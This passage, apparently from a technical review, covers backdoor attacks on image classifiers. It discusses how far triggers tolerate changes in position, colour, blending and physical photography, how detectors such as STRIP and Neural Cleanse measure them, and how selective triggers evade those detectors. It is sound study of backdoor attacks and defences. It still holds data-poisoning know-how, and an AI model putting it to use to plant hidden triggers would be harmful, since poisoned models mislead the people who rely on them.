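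Small patches on MNIST and CIFAR-10 worked about equally well in all four corners. When the patch was in the middle, most networks had an ASR of about 10% until it reached 8% of the image's width. On TinyImageNet, by contrast, ASR was mostly near 0% for corner patches and much higher for patches in the middle. Abad and colleagues suggest this is because objects in TinyImageNet are less often centred.

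The effect of the patch's colour similarly depended on the background. A black patch failed in the corners of MNIST images, which are already black, while a white one worked. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, GoogLeNet's ASR rose from 10% with a small black patch to almost 90% with a white one. The white patch was also in a different corner, but white had the same advantage when both patches were in the top right.

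Some of these failures may come from how the team trained the networks. They started with networks pretrained on ordinary photographs, enlarged the images to between 64 and 224 pixels, and in most cases retrained little more than the final layer. If the frozen layers barely respond to a patch, the final layer has little to link to the target class. AlexNet had an ASR near zero when the team retrained only its final layer, but began to learn the backdoor when they unfroze all its fully connected layers.

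Abad and colleagues infer that convolutional networks sometimes use a pattern's absolute location. The flipped and shifted squares support this more directly, since differences between separately trained models could also arise because a patch in the middle covers part of the object while one in the corner covers only background.

### Detectors as measurements of the activation region

Some defences check an image for a trigger by changing the image and seeing how the prediction changes. Their results are also evidence of which changes a trigger survives. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) blended each incoming image with 100 randomly chosen clean ones. A blend of a cat and a lorry should make the network uncertain, but if the cat picture contains a trigger, the network may still confidently choose the target class.

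STRIP measures that uncertainty with entropy. If y₁ to y_M are the probabilities that the network gives to the M classes, the entropy of one prediction is

H = −(y₁ log₂ y₁ + … + y_M log₂ y_M).

Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and about 3.3 when ten classes share it equally. STRIP averages the entropy over the 100 blends and flags images with a low average. This measures how confident the network is about each blend, not whether it predicts the same class every time. In one MNIST example, however, the network always classified the triggered images as the target digit across 1,000 blends.

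STRIP found a wide gap in entropy between clean and triggered images for one trigger on CIFAR-10. The lowest entropy among 2,000 clean images was 0.029, and the highest among 2,000 triggered images was below 0.00000001. STRIP did less well with a small square on MNIST. It missed 1.85% of triggered digits at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of clean ones, although the paper says that misses were always below 1% at this setting.

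The earlier threshold model may explain why the trigger survived blending, even though an opaque square faded to half strength in the opacity grids worked on only about half the images. Blending weakens the whole image, including the evidence for its true class, while fading weakens only the trigger. Suppose that the true class leads the target by 6 points, that an opaque trigger adds 12 points to the target, and that a blend gives each of its two images half the weight. In the blend, the trigger adds 6 points and each picture's own class leads by only about 3, so the target wins. Fading the trigger alone also reduces its contribution to 6 points, but these only cancel the true class's full lead of 6.

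*SCALE-UP* (2023) found a similar consistency when it multiplied all the pixel values in an image. Predictions for triggered images changed much less than those for clean ones. For a black and white patch, this may be partly because multiplication leaves the patch unchanged while the photograph around it washes out. Black pixels have a value of zero, and white pixels are already at the maximum. Neither this method nor STRIP moves the trigger, so both could succeed against a backdoor that fails when the trigger shifts by three pixels.

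Tolerance of blending also depends on the kind of backdoor. Gao and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network whose trigger was meant to work on only seven of the ten classes. The ASR averaged 98.2% on images from those classes, but was 19.7% on ships and 12.4% on lorries. This backdoor also depends on the image's content, which blending in a ship changes, so the same trigger at the same strength and position can activate it in one image but not another. STRIP was much less reliable here, and Gao and colleagues treat such backdoors as an unsolved problem. In a small test, STRIP also could not distinguish triggered images from clean ones for the attack described in *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024).

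## Photographs of physical triggers

A photograph of a real sticker or pair of glasses combines many changes at once, whereas software can shift a trigger by three pixels and leave the rest of the image unchanged.

Turning a flat sticker 60 degrees away from the camera halves its apparent width but not its height. Doubling the distance halves both, so the sticker covers a quarter as many pixels. Poor focus blends its edges into the background, and hair or a branch may hide part of it. Shade darkens it, and most cameras then adjust the exposure and colour of the whole picture. The same yellow sticker can therefore have quite different pixel values in two photographs taken on the same afternoon.

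The ASR over a set of photographs is a weighted average. If p(s) is the share of photographs with camera conditions s, then

ASR over the photographs = the sum over all s of p(s) · ASR(s).

An ASR of 80% could mean that the trigger works on 80% of images from every angle, or that it always works from four angles and never from a fifth. Testing every combination of five values each for angle, distance, lighting, focus, covering and colour would take 15,625 (5⁶) photographs, so researchers use a sample. Success on a varied sample is good evidence that the activation region extends in several directions at once. But the overall success rate can't show which change caused the failures, especially since some changes occur together, such as when a distant sticker looks smaller and often blurrier.

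### Pasted and photographed training triggers

What a photographic test shows also depends on the training images. If the attacker pasted a digital pattern onto them, a test with a real object shows whether the backdoor transfers from the digital trigger to the physical one. If the poisoned images were photographs of the object, the test photographs are new examples of something the network trained on, so a high ASR is not evidence of transfer.

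The BadNets photograph of a Post-it note and the sticker tests of Lin and colleagues both examine transfer, but neither gives a success rate over a known number of photographs. *BadCLIP++* (2026), on backdoors in models that learn from images and text together, describes a fuller test. The team printed the patches from the training images, stuck them on more than ten kinds of object, such as fruit, dishes and food packages, and photographed them with two phones. They didn't edit the photographs or adapt the models. Ordinary printing slightly changed the patches' colours, edges and size, so the test still combines the printer's errors with the camera's.

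Transfer may not be reliable. According to *BadDet+* (2026), Doan and colleagues found in 2024 that attacks with synthetic triggers generalise poorly to physical objects such as traffic signs. They therefore added images of physical triggers to the training data. *FIGhost* (2025), which uses fluorescent ink on traffic signs, also describes digital attacks as hard to carry out physically and very sensitive to the surroundings.

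### One face photograph and its noisy copies

In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen and colleagues allowed for the fact that different cameras record the same face differently. The trigger in one of their attacks is a whole photograph of a face, and they required the attack to work on every slightly different version of it. For a photograph x with pixel values from 0 to 255, the set of versions is

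Σ(x) = { clip(x + δ) : every entry of δ lies between −5 and 5 },

where δ is noise and "clip" keeps the result between 0 and 255. The attacker is therefore aiming at a neighbourhood of images instead of a single point. Σ(x) is the set that the attacker wants the activation region to contain.

The team added five noisy copies of the photograph, labelled as another person, to a training set of around 600,000 images. They then tested the model on the original photograph and 20 new noisy copies. In all ten repetitions of the experiment, the attack success rate was 100%. When they used a different photograph as the trigger at test time, the attack never worked.

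This neighbourhood is small. Uniform noise between −5 and 5 has a standard deviation of 10/√12, or about 2.9, which gives a PSNR of roughly 39 decibels. Li and colleagues used noise about seven times as strong in their CIFAR-10 tests. The weaker noise would probably not change a face-recognition network's output on any photograph, so the perfect score isn't very surprising.

The attack also worked with each of 50 new camera photographs as the trigger. However, the paper doesn't describe training on one photograph of a person and testing on another in which the head is turned or the expression is different. An attacker standing in front of a camera would need the attack to work despite such changes.

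### Glasses from five angles

Chen and colleagues took the 50 photographs for a test with real glasses. Five friends wore black sunglasses and red-framed reading glasses, and the team photographed each person in each pair from five angles. To test the model on one person, they trained it on the 20 photographs of the other four in the same glasses, so it had never trained on the tested person's face.

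They also added up to 180 images with the glasses digitally blended over other faces, because the blended attack needed both real photographs and edited images. The result is therefore not a pure test of transfer. Blending makes the pasted glasses fainter than real ones, so the attack also relies on the backdoor's tolerance for stronger triggers, which the opacity grids show.

With the sunglasses, two of the five people had an ASR of 100% when the training data included 20 photographs and 20 edited images. The other three stayed below 100% even with 200 poisoned images. The reading glasses worked less well, although every person had an ASR of at least 20% with 80 poisoned images. These percentages are very coarse because each person had only five test photographs. An ASR of 20% is a single success, and five successes out of five rule out only true success rates below about 55%, by the usual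 statistical standard.

The reading glasses may have done worse because thin frames cover less of the face. The team saw the same difference in digital tests with 57 poisoned images, where large black frames had an ASR of 7.25%, while purple sunglasses of the same size exceeded 90%.

Some photographs taken from extreme angles activated the backdoor even though they showed little more than the side of the glasses. This is evidence that the backdoor tolerates changes in angle, although the training photographs probably showed the other four people from similar angles.

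Whether a photograph triggered the backdoor also depended on the network. In a version of the attack with opaque pasted glasses, 40 poisoned images gave an ASR of 80% for one person in reading glasses on VGG-Face, a network pretrained on faces. On the smaller DeepID network, the ASR for the same person was only 40%, even with 200 poisoned images.

### Nine objects in face recognition

In *Backdoor Attacks on Facial Recognition in the Physical World* (2020), Wenger, Passanati and colleagues ran a much larger study with real objects in both training and testing. They used a phone to take 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, indoors and outdoors. The nine triggers were a bandana, sunglasses, a white sticker, coloured dots, two face tattoos and three designs of clip-on earring. For each trigger, they retrained the last two layers of VGG-Face ten times, with a different volunteer as the target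 class each time and a poisoning rate of 30%.

They then repeated the experiment with clean photographs of 65 public figures added to the training data, which made 75 classes. The table gives the average ASR in percent.

| Trigger | 10 people | 75 people |
|---|---|---|
| Bandana | over 95 | 97.7 |
| Sunglasses | over 95 | 91.2 |
| White sticker | over 95 | 72.9 |
| Tattoo, outline | at least 97 | 95.7 |
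| Tattoo, filled in | at least 97 | 91.7 |
| Coloured dots | at least 97 | 84.3 |
| Yellow earrings | about 70 | 64.4 |
| Sparkly earrings | about 70 | 63.7 |
| Black earrings | about 70 | 51.2 |

The team tuned the training settings for the ten-person models but not for the larger ones, which may explain part of the sticker's drop.

These rates come from fairly easy photographs. The main test used sharp, well-lit headshots taken from straight ahead, so angle and distance varied little. The team also split each object's photographs randomly between training and testing, so the same volunteers could appear in both. They trained on flipped, rotated and slightly shifted copies as well, which widens the range of positions the network responds to. The 50 photographs of glasses, though few, are more informative about tolerance to angle.

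Each object appeared in 160 photographs. A poisoning rate of 30% would use about 137 of them for training and leave about 23 for testing each model. The triggers on the face worked equally well at a poisoning rate of 10%, which would leave more than 120 test photographs, so a small test set probably doesn't explain their high success rates.

### Why the earrings did worse

The dots and tattoos were also small, so size can't be the main reason for the earrings' lower attack success rate (ASR). Wenger and colleagues tested three other explanations.

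The poor results with earrings weren't specific to VGG-Face, since four other pretrained networks showed the same pattern. They also weren't caused by the earrings moving or disappearing behind hair, because the ASR fell to 41.0% when the team digitally pasted identical, fully visible earrings onto every ear.

The tests supported location as the explanation. When the team edited the photographs to put the black earrings in the middle of the face, the earrings' ASR rose from 71% to 93%. Moving the sunglasses to the neck lowered their ASR from 96% to 75%, and the same move lowered the bandana's from 99% to 68%. This is probably because the networks had learned to tell people apart by their faces, so the layers that the team left unchanged pass on little information about anything outside the face.

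The team trained new models for each location, so the results don't show how an already trained model responds when someone pushes the sunglasses up onto their hair.

### Lighting, blur and noise

Wenger and colleagues also used Photoshop to change one condition at a time in the real photographs, which separates camera effects that otherwise occur together. Making the pictures darker or brighter barely changed the ASR of the six triggers on the face. This is a mild test of lighting because a uniform change adds no shadows and no glare on the lenses.

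Heavy blur and compression lowered clean accuracy more than ASR. Noise lowered ASR more than clean accuracy, especially for the tattoos and the white sticker. Li and colleagues found the opposite on CIFAR-10, where a black and white square still worked as a trigger under noise that ruined clean accuracy. A thin tattoo on skin has less contrast than that square, and the network may still recognise a noisy face by its larger features. The bandana, which covers a large area, kept a high ASR in all three tests.

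Blending a photograph with another image often destroyed these triggers, and existing detectors were less reliable against them than against digital ones.

### Look-alikes that activate the backdoor by accident

A real object usually has many look-alikes. Wenger and colleagues photographed the volunteers wearing 26 common accessories, including masks, scarves, headbands and jewellery, and counted how often each accessory activated a backdoor they had trained with a different object.

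In the bandana models, more than half of the accessories activated the backdoor over 50% of the time, with particularly high rates for headbands and hats. A headband might pass for a near-copy of the bandana, but a hat is too different, so the activation region contained alternative triggers as well as near-copies. Finding these alternatives did not require a computational search.

The sunglasses models were more selective. The 26 accessories activated the backdoor 20% of the time on average, and only one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses activated it. Some of that 20% may be misclassification unrelated to the backdoor, since a mask hides much of the face.

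The backdoor was this selective because three volunteers wore ordinary glasses in their clean photographs. When the team trained new models on only the remaining seven people, all 15 pairs of sunglasses activated the backdoor 100% of the time, and the average activation rate for the other 26 accessories rose above 50%.

Removing three people also left the models with fewer classes and images, but that seems unlikely to explain a change from one pair of sunglasses to all 15. More plausibly, the network had learned from the clean photographs of these people in glasses that something over the eyes was not enough to indicate the target. The attacker had no part in this. The yellow warning signs in the BadNets data could have had a similar effect, but nobody tested that.

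This may also explain a conflicting result from Chen and colleagues, who found that glasses different from those used in training never activated the backdoor. Their training set contained 1,283 people from YouTube videos, some of whom almost certainly wore glasses. Training the model to recognise those people correctly would have made it less likely to treat all glasses as the trigger.

An attacker can also deliberately make a backdoor less likely to activate by accident. When the team added correctly labelled photographs of the volunteers in five other bandanas to the training data, accidental activations of the bandana backdoor fell sharply but didn't stop.

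### Clothing, mugs and traffic cones

Object detectors have to find things of any size anywhere in a scene, so a physical trigger for a detector has to work over a wider range of positions and distances than a trigger in a headshot. In most published attacks on detectors, the researchers trained the network to handle that range.

According to *CIS-BA* (2025), the first physical attack on object detectors used a T-shirt as the trigger. In that study and its follow-up, the researchers poisoned the training data with many real photographs, and added more from situations in which the backdoor had worked badly. A T-shirt creases and stretches as its wearer moves, so a few photographs would cover little of the variation. But the backdoor's success in a given situation may be due to the added photographs, and the activation region would probably have been smaller without them.

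*Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) reports that earlier attacks on detectors worked digitally but were not robust to physical conditions. Its attack scales the trigger to the object to imitate the effect of distance, much as BadNets scaled its stickers to the sign. It also trains the detector on computed noise that stands in for physical disturbances. The paper reports that the backdoor worked in digital, simulated and real scenes, and when objects rotated vertically.

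*DETOUR* (2026) combines physical and digital poisoning, with a real mug as the trigger. The team captured images of the mug from several viewpoints and used software to insert them into the training images at many positions and sizes. The paper reports that the attack is highly effective in real scenes with the mug in arbitrary positions.

The 2025 survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* concludes that physical triggers often work well but are sensitive to placement, viewpoint and image quality. It cites 2020 experiments by Wenger and colleagues, which support the claims about placement and image quality much better than the claim about viewpoint.

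Look-alikes may also be a serious problem for triggers in street scenes. *FIGhost* lists traffic cones among the physical triggers in earlier work, and such a trigger affects objects whether or not the attacker wants it to at that moment. Manufacturers make cones to look alike, so a backdoor that responds to one cone from any angle would probably respond to the cones at most roadworks.

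## Models trained to ignore near-copies

Wenger and colleagues' sunglasses backdoor was much more selective when some of the clean training photographs showed ordinary glasses. This suggests that a backdoor's tolerance for near-copies depends largely on what is missing from the training images. Several groups have tested this more directly by training models on images with a wrong or altered trigger that kept their true labels.

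This extra training made backdoors much more selective and lowered the ASR only slightly, which suggests that tolerance is not simply a property of neural networks. However, most of the triggers the models learned to ignore were quite different from a faded or shifted sticker.

### The cross-trigger test

*Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020) gives every image its own trigger. A generator network computes a pattern from each image, and the attacker blends the pattern into that image. The attacker trains the generator together with the classifier, using a loss term that pushes the generator to produce different patterns for different images.

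A trigger made for one image is supposed to fail on all others. The cross-trigger test measures this by putting another image's trigger on each test image and counting how often the classifier still gives the true label. Nguyen and Tran also trained the classifier on such mismatched images, with their true labels. The table gives their results in percent.

| Dataset | Accuracy without a trigger | ASR with the image's own trigger | Accuracy with another image's trigger |
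|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.54 | 99.54 | 95.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.65 | 99.32 | 88.16 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 99.27 | 99.84 | 96.80 |

The last column reports accuracy, so it gives only an upper bound on how often a wrong trigger activated the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, that bound is 11.84% of test images. The true figure is probably nearer 6% or 7%, because the classifier also misclassifies about 5% of images without a trigger.

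When Nguyen and Tran left the mismatched images out of training, clean accuracy and ASR on CIFAR-10 stayed the same, but cross-trigger accuracy fell to about 10%. A classifier that assigned every image to the target class would also score 10%, since a tenth of the test images belong to that class, so almost every wrong trigger must have activated the backdoor. Clean accuracy and ASR therefore can't distinguish a model trained to ignore wrong triggers from one trained by plain poisoning.

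The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of training on mismatched images, because the generator learns alongside the classifier and leaving those images out may also have changed the triggers. But cross-trigger accuracy also rose with the share of mismatched images in training, from 80% at a 2.5% share to 93% at a 50% share.

### Random warps with the true label

*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) uses a slight warp of the whole image as the trigger. Every triggered image gets the same warp, which moves neighbouring pixels together. In what the paper calls noise mode, the training also includes images with a random displacement added to the warp at every pixel, and these images keep their true labels. The altered warps are variations on the training trigger itself, so they are closer to near-copies than another image's pattern is.

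The backdoor had an ASR of at least 98.8% on all four datasets. With the altered warps, the models correctly classified 98.2% of images on MNIST, 93.6% on CIFAR-10, 98.0% on GTSRB and 76.7% on CelebA, which is 0.6 to 2.3 points below clean accuracy. Nguyen and Tran also trained eight CIFAR-10 models with eight different warps. Accuracy on altered warps varied by only about 0.4 points, so the selectivity isn't due to chance in a single training run.

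It is less clear what the models learned to reject. The training warp is smooth, and adding a separate random displacement at every pixel makes it rough. A network could pass the test by ignoring all rough warps, even if it responded to every smooth one. Testing a trained model on a weaker version of its warp, or on a different smooth warp, would help show whether this happened, but Nguyen and Tran report no such test.

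WaNet models trained without noise mode had clean accuracy and attack success rates similar to those trained with it, but trigger inversion suggested that they had learned pixel-level side effects of the warping instead of the warp itself. The WaNet paper doesn't give these models' accuracy on altered warps, so it lacks the before-and-after comparison that makes the cross-trigger results informative.

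### One trigger for each group of images

Cheng, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *LOTUS*, divided the images of one class into groups and gave each group its own coloured patch, meant to work only on images from that group. For their main comparison, they trained ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 with four groups. They formed these groups from similarities in a network's internal activations, so a person would struggle to say what the images in a group have in common.

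The three models in the table differ in which wrong triggers appeared on correctly labeled training images. The other columns give the ASR in percent.

| Wrong triggers in training | Right patch | One wrong patch | Several patches at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.80 | 97.86 | 97.88 |
| One wrong patch | 94.20 | 18.95 | 73.88 |
| One wrong patch, or the right patch with a wrong one | 91.40 | 14.15 | 0.02 |

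In the first model, each patch appeared only on its own group during training, but it later triggered the backdoor on the other groups too. The rule "any of these patches means the target class" fits the training images as well as the intended rule does, and it is simpler because the network can ignore the groups.

Training on single wrong patches largely stopped them from triggering the backdoor alone, but combinations of patches still had an average ASR of 73.88%. The threshold model from the opacity experiments may explain this. Suppose that the true class leads the target by 6 points and the right patch adds 12 points to the target. The network gives the true label for a single wrong patch as long as that patch adds fewer than 6 points. Even if the wrong patch adds none, an image with both the right and wrong patches still gets 12 points for the target, which is enough to change the label.

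With training on pairs, the wrong patch now has to take away more than 6 points when the right one is present, and further wrong patches may take away even more. That would explain why the third model also rejected combinations that weren't in its training data. Four patches allow 11 combinations of two or more, and the training data included only three of them for each group.

Cheng and colleagues propose a similar rule. For any combination of patches, they look at its largest parts that appeared in training. If all these parts had the same label, they expect the model to return that label. Otherwise, they treat the outcome as undecided. They present this rule as a hypothesis that would be difficult to prove.

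The resulting boundary is still far from exact. Cheng and colleagues report an average ASR of 3.04% across all wrong patches and combinations in the third model, but many combinations have an ASR near zero, which lowers the average. One wrong patch still works about one time in seven. Training against wrong triggers can also make the backdoor less reliable on exact copies of the trigger. The right patch's ASR fell from 98.80% to 91.40%. In a separate test, Cheng and colleagues put slightly less weight on this training, and the ASR rose from 93.8% to 98.2%.

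### Different triggers without training on mismatches

Giving every image a different trigger doesn't by itself make a backdoor selective. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) used a network that hides the same short text in every image as noise. The noise depends on the image, but the training never included images that carried another image's noise and kept their true label.

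The team tested ResNet-18 models on 200 classes from the ImageNet photograph collection and on the faces of 100 people from MS-Celeb-1M. When each image carried its own trigger, the attack succeeded on 99.5% of the ImageNet images and 100% of the faces. When each carried another image's trigger, it succeeded on 23.3% of the ImageNet images and 98.1% of the faces.

In this study of sample-specific triggers, Li and colleagues suggest that triggers transfer between faces because most faces have similar features. They also aligned and cropped the face photographs, so noise computed for one face would land on much the same features of another. ImageNet photographs have less in common, and noise computed for one scene may no longer carry the hidden text when added to another.

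The ImageNet backdoor was fairly selective even without mismatched training images, which suggests that their absence isn't the only cause of tolerance. (The 23.3% is an ASR, so it isn't directly comparable with the accuracies in the cross-trigger test.) But nearly every wrong trigger worked on the faces, the CIFAR-10 model trained without mismatched images and the first LOTUS model. Networks seem to learn a broad rule by default when the training images allow it, and the ImageNet model is an exception that depends on the data.

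### Incomplete copies and how to score exclusivity

Another image's trigger or another group's patch is not a near-copy, so a model could reject all of them and still respond to its own trigger at half opacity or two pixels to the left. In *BELT*, Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2023) addressed near-copies more directly by training on images that carried incomplete copies of the trigger, again with the true labels. They report that this barely reduced clean accuracy or ASR on the complete trigger.

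They also propose a score for what they call exclusivity, meaning how precisely a backdoor responds to its trigger. A search looks for the largest change to the trigger that still activates the backdoor. If r is the size of this change as a fraction of the largest change that the pixel range allows, and N is the number of pixels in the trigger, then for pixel values from 0 to 1

exclusivity = 1 − r^√N.

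A score of 0% means that the backdoor still works after the largest possible change to the trigger, and 100% means that only the exact trigger activates it. Qiu and colleagues found a low score for an ordinary BadNets backdoor with a 6-by-6-pixel patch.

The exponent, √N, makes high scores harder to interpret. It is 6 for a 6-by-6 patch, so a backdoor that tolerates a change half as large as the maximum has an exclusivity of 1 − 0.5⁶, or 98.4%. A backdoor with a score close to 100% may therefore still respond to badly altered copies. The score also measures changes by their L2 distance, which exaggerates small shifts. Because the score depends on the single largest change that the search finds, it doesn't give the share of ordinary near-copies that activate the backdoor.

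### Selectivity, cameras and compression

All five studies report that their selective backdoors were harder for existing detectors to find, which gives attackers a reason to want them. But Qiu and colleagues warn that too much exclusivity makes a trigger fragile, so that even a minor disturbance stops it from working. This is plausible, though how fragile the trigger becomes should depend on which variants the model learned to ignore. A model trained to ignore faded squares would probably also ignore a real square in the shade. Training it to ignore other images' triggers might not add any fragility, because photographing an image or saving it as a JPEG doesn't turn its trigger into another image's.

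Two of the studies measured both how selective the backdoor was and how well it survived some form of processing. Nguyen and Tran ran the CIFAR-10 model from the cross-trigger test on images that they had smoothed or reduced to fewer colours. The stronger smoothing cut clean accuracy from 94.65% to 35.24%, but the ASR stayed above 99%. The most severe colour reduction left clean accuracy at 22.87% and the ASR at 89.94%.

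These rates could be misleading if heavy processing alone pushed images towards the target class, and the paper doesn't report how often that happened. A second CIFAR-10 model gives better evidence because its trigger moves each image to the next class in the list instead of to a single target. Under the stronger smoothing, this model gave the true label to 34.8% of clean images and the next label to 35.3% of triggered ones. It could hardly have done this unless it recognised the trigger about as well as it recognised the picture.

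The backdoor therefore still worked after smoothing, but it may no longer have been selective. Nguyen and Tran did not repeat the cross-trigger test on smoothed images. Smoothing might erase the details that distinguish one image's trigger from another's, in which case triggers made for other images would also work.

Nguyen and Tran tested WaNet by using a phone to photograph 50 clean and 50 triggered images displayed on a screen. Clean accuracy was 98% and the attack success rate was 96% (48 of 50), which is consistent with a true rate of about 86% to 99%. The paper's example uses CIFAR-10 classes, so the model was probably the one that gave the true label to 93.6% of images with altered warps.

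This test is easier than photographing a sticker on a sign. The warp is part of the displayed picture, so it can't slip, tear or catch the light separately. Nguyen and Tran also chose a kind of warp that differs from the tilting and stretching caused by a change of viewpoint, which may have made it easier for the network to ignore the camera's distortions. They did not photograph any images with altered warps.

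Both results count against the strongest version of the trade-off, in which any gain in selectivity makes a backdoor useless outside the laboratory. But they don't show that a selective backdoor works as well there as an ordinary one, because neither study reports comparing the two with the same trigger on the same photographs or compressed files. Cheng and colleagues describe no camera or compression tests for LOTUS.

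Abad and colleagues assume that realistic triggers survive small disturbances, but they don't specify how large a disturbance a trigger must survive. A highly selective backdoor could therefore satisfy their assumption and still fail in an ordinary photograph.

The conflict should be greatest for backdoors trained to ignore incomplete copies of the trigger, because a real sticker often becomes incomplete when a branch covers a corner or an edge peels off. A fair test would be to photograph partly covered stickers and compare the attack success rate of a model with this training to that of one without it.

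## Searching finished models for other patterns that work

The tests described so far altered a known trigger, so they covered only variants that somebody thought to try. Trigger inversion instead searches a finished model for any small pattern that makes the model assign most images to one class. The pattern it finds often differs from the attacker's trigger.

The results of such a search are harder to interpret than those from varying the trigger's opacity, because a pattern it finds may exploit an ordinary weakness of the network rather than the backdoor.

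### How Neural Cleanse searches

Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse* (2019), introduced the method that most later searches build on. For each class t, it looks for a pattern p and a mask m that together turn clean images into images the model f assigns to t. Tao, Shen and colleagues, in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (2022), give the quantity to minimise as

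L(f(x′), t) + λ · ‖m‖₁, where x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p.

The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. A mask value of 0 leaves the pixel of the clean image x unchanged, 1 replaces it with the pattern's pixel, and 0.3 blends the pattern in at 30% opacity. The loss L falls as the model becomes more confident that the altered images belong to t. The term ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the mask's values, which measures the pattern's size, and λ is the weight given to that size. According to *BEAGLE* (2023), the method gradually raises λ to find a small trigger.

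Some pattern will work for every class if it is large enough, since a full picture of a dog makes the model answer "dog". Neural Cleanse therefore looks for a class whose pattern is unusually small. As *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) explains, it compares the classes using the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the sizes from their own median. The anomaly index of a pattern of size s is

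|s − median| / (1.4826 · MAD),

and an index above 2 for a small pattern counts as a sign of a backdoor. Suppose that the patterns for nine classes have sizes 50, 52, 55, 58, 60, 62, 65, 68 and 70, and the pattern for the tenth has size 12. The median is 59 and the MAD is 6.5, so the small pattern's index is 47/9.64, or about 4.9. If the search had stopped at a size of 45 for that class, the index would be only 1.5 and the model would pass.

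The method assumes that the trigger works on images from any class, as *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out. To find a trigger that only makes the model mistake one class for another, a defender would have to search every ordered pair of classes. ImageNet has 999,000 such pairs. At about four minutes each, the speed Tao and colleagues report for their faster method, the search would take one machine almost eight years.

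### How recovered patterns compare with the real trigger

*Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) studies backdoors that become active when someone compresses the model. The patterns Neural Cleanse recovered closely resembled the real trigger whenever it detected the backdoor, but mostly lacked the trigger's characteristics when it didn't. The paper attributes this to the method's instability, since it needs careful tuning for each dataset, model, and trigger size, shape and pattern. Showing only the patterns from successful detections would therefore make recovery look more accurate than it is.

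Even a search that works perfectly is unlikely to recover the whole trigger. Suppose that a white patch of 6 by 6 pixels adds 12 points to the target class's score, with each pixel contributing equally, and that the true class leads the target by 4 to 8 points. Then 24 of the 36 pixels are enough to change the label on every image, and the size term removes the rest. The search would return an incomplete copy of the trigger, whose success would be evidence that the backdoor tolerates incomplete copies.

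The size of the recovered pattern depends on the search method as well as the trigger. Tao and colleagues show results for two backdoored models from TrojAI, a competition for scanners that detect such models. Neural Cleanse found patterns that changed 381 and 616 pixels, while their own method found patterns that changed 86 and 351. A recovered pattern of several hundred pixels therefore doesn't mean that the backdoor needs that many.

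Poor resemblance matters because defenders use the recovered pattern to repair the model. They add it to clean images, keep the true labels and retrain the model on them. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) reports that this repair works much less well when the recovered pattern differs from the original trigger, and that the search becomes less effective for larger triggers.

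These comparisons involve two claims, that near-copies of the trigger work and that patterns unlike the trigger also work. A recovered fragment of the trigger supports the first claim. Evidence for one claim doesn't establish the other, because a backdoor could respond to a bright patch of noise but fail when the original square moves by three pixels. Searches mostly provide evidence about patterns unlike the trigger, because a search that only tries to make the pattern small and effective doesn't systematically try faded, shifted or enlarged copies.

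### Small working patterns in honest models

The main objection to treating every recovered pattern as a trigger is that searches also find working patterns in clean models, meaning models that nobody poisoned. Tao and colleagues searched a clean CIFAR-10 model for a pattern for each of the 90 ordered pairs of classes. The patterns had an average ASR of 78.2% on test images of the class they were meant to change. The table gives examples from CIFAR-10, whose images have 1,024 pixels, and from a clean ImageNet model, whose images have 50,176.

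| Honest model and class pair | Neural Cleanse, pixels | ASR (%) | Tao and colleagues, pixels | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, aeroplane to dog | 725 | 66 | 39 | 83 |
| ImageNet, turtle to kangaroo | 26,583 | 28 | 822 | 70 |
| ImageNet, turtle to robin | 26,094 | 34 | 467 | 60 |
| ImageNet, cat to snowbird | 25,887 | 58 | 519 | 66 |

A pattern of 39 pixels is about the size of a 6-by-6 patch. If the same pattern had come from a backdoored model, its attack success rate of 83% would have looked like good evidence of an alternative trigger.

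Neural Cleanse makes clean models look safer than they are because it has trouble optimising the mask and pattern together. It tends to change many pixels slightly, and its patterns rely on these faint changes. When Tao and colleagues removed the faintest ones until the CIFAR-10 patterns were as small as those from their own method, the average ASR fell from 65.5% to 39.8%. Their method drops the mask and penalises the change to each pixel directly. On eight ImageNet pairs, it raised the average ASR from 42% to 62% with patterns that changed less than 2% of the image. If a search finds no small pattern in a clean model, the search may therefore have been too weak.

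The choice of search also matters for backdoored models. Tao and colleagues tested the published WaNet models, whose trigger is a slight warp of the whole image. Neural Cleanse gave anomaly indices between 1.0 and 1.7 on the four datasets, so all four models passed as clean. The new search gave indices between 2.3 and 3.2, so all four counted as backdoored. Tao and colleagues found that the models had picked up low-level features such as curly lines. This suggests that a small pattern can partly replace a whole-image warp, although a person would never confuse the two.

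Some patterns in honest models are ordinary features of the target class. If one person in a face dataset always wears the same unusual glasses, an honest model may recognise that person by the glasses alone. *Pick your Poison* (2023) describes a pattern that Neural Cleanse recovered from a CIFAR-10 model. The pattern looked like an aeroplane and made the model answer "aeroplane", which is reasonable behaviour. The paper also shows a recovered pattern that almost always made the model answer with a class that nobody had poisoned.

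Comparing classes partly controls for such patterns, because a pattern stands out only if it is much smaller than the rest. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (2021) adds a comparison over time. Patterns for unpoisoned classes may be small at first, but they don't keep shrinking much as the search continues. In one TrojAI model, the true target's pattern was very large after the first round and stood out only later. Both comparisons are statistical, though, and neither shows which mechanism inside the network a pattern uses.

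The patterns from clean models in the table are easier to find than a typical trigger, because each only has to change the model's prediction for images of one class. A pattern that makes a model classify turtles as kangaroos may have no effect on pictures of lorries. The objection is therefore strongest when a study looks at single images or single pairs of classes, and weaker when one small pattern works on images of every class.

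### A whole range of working triggers

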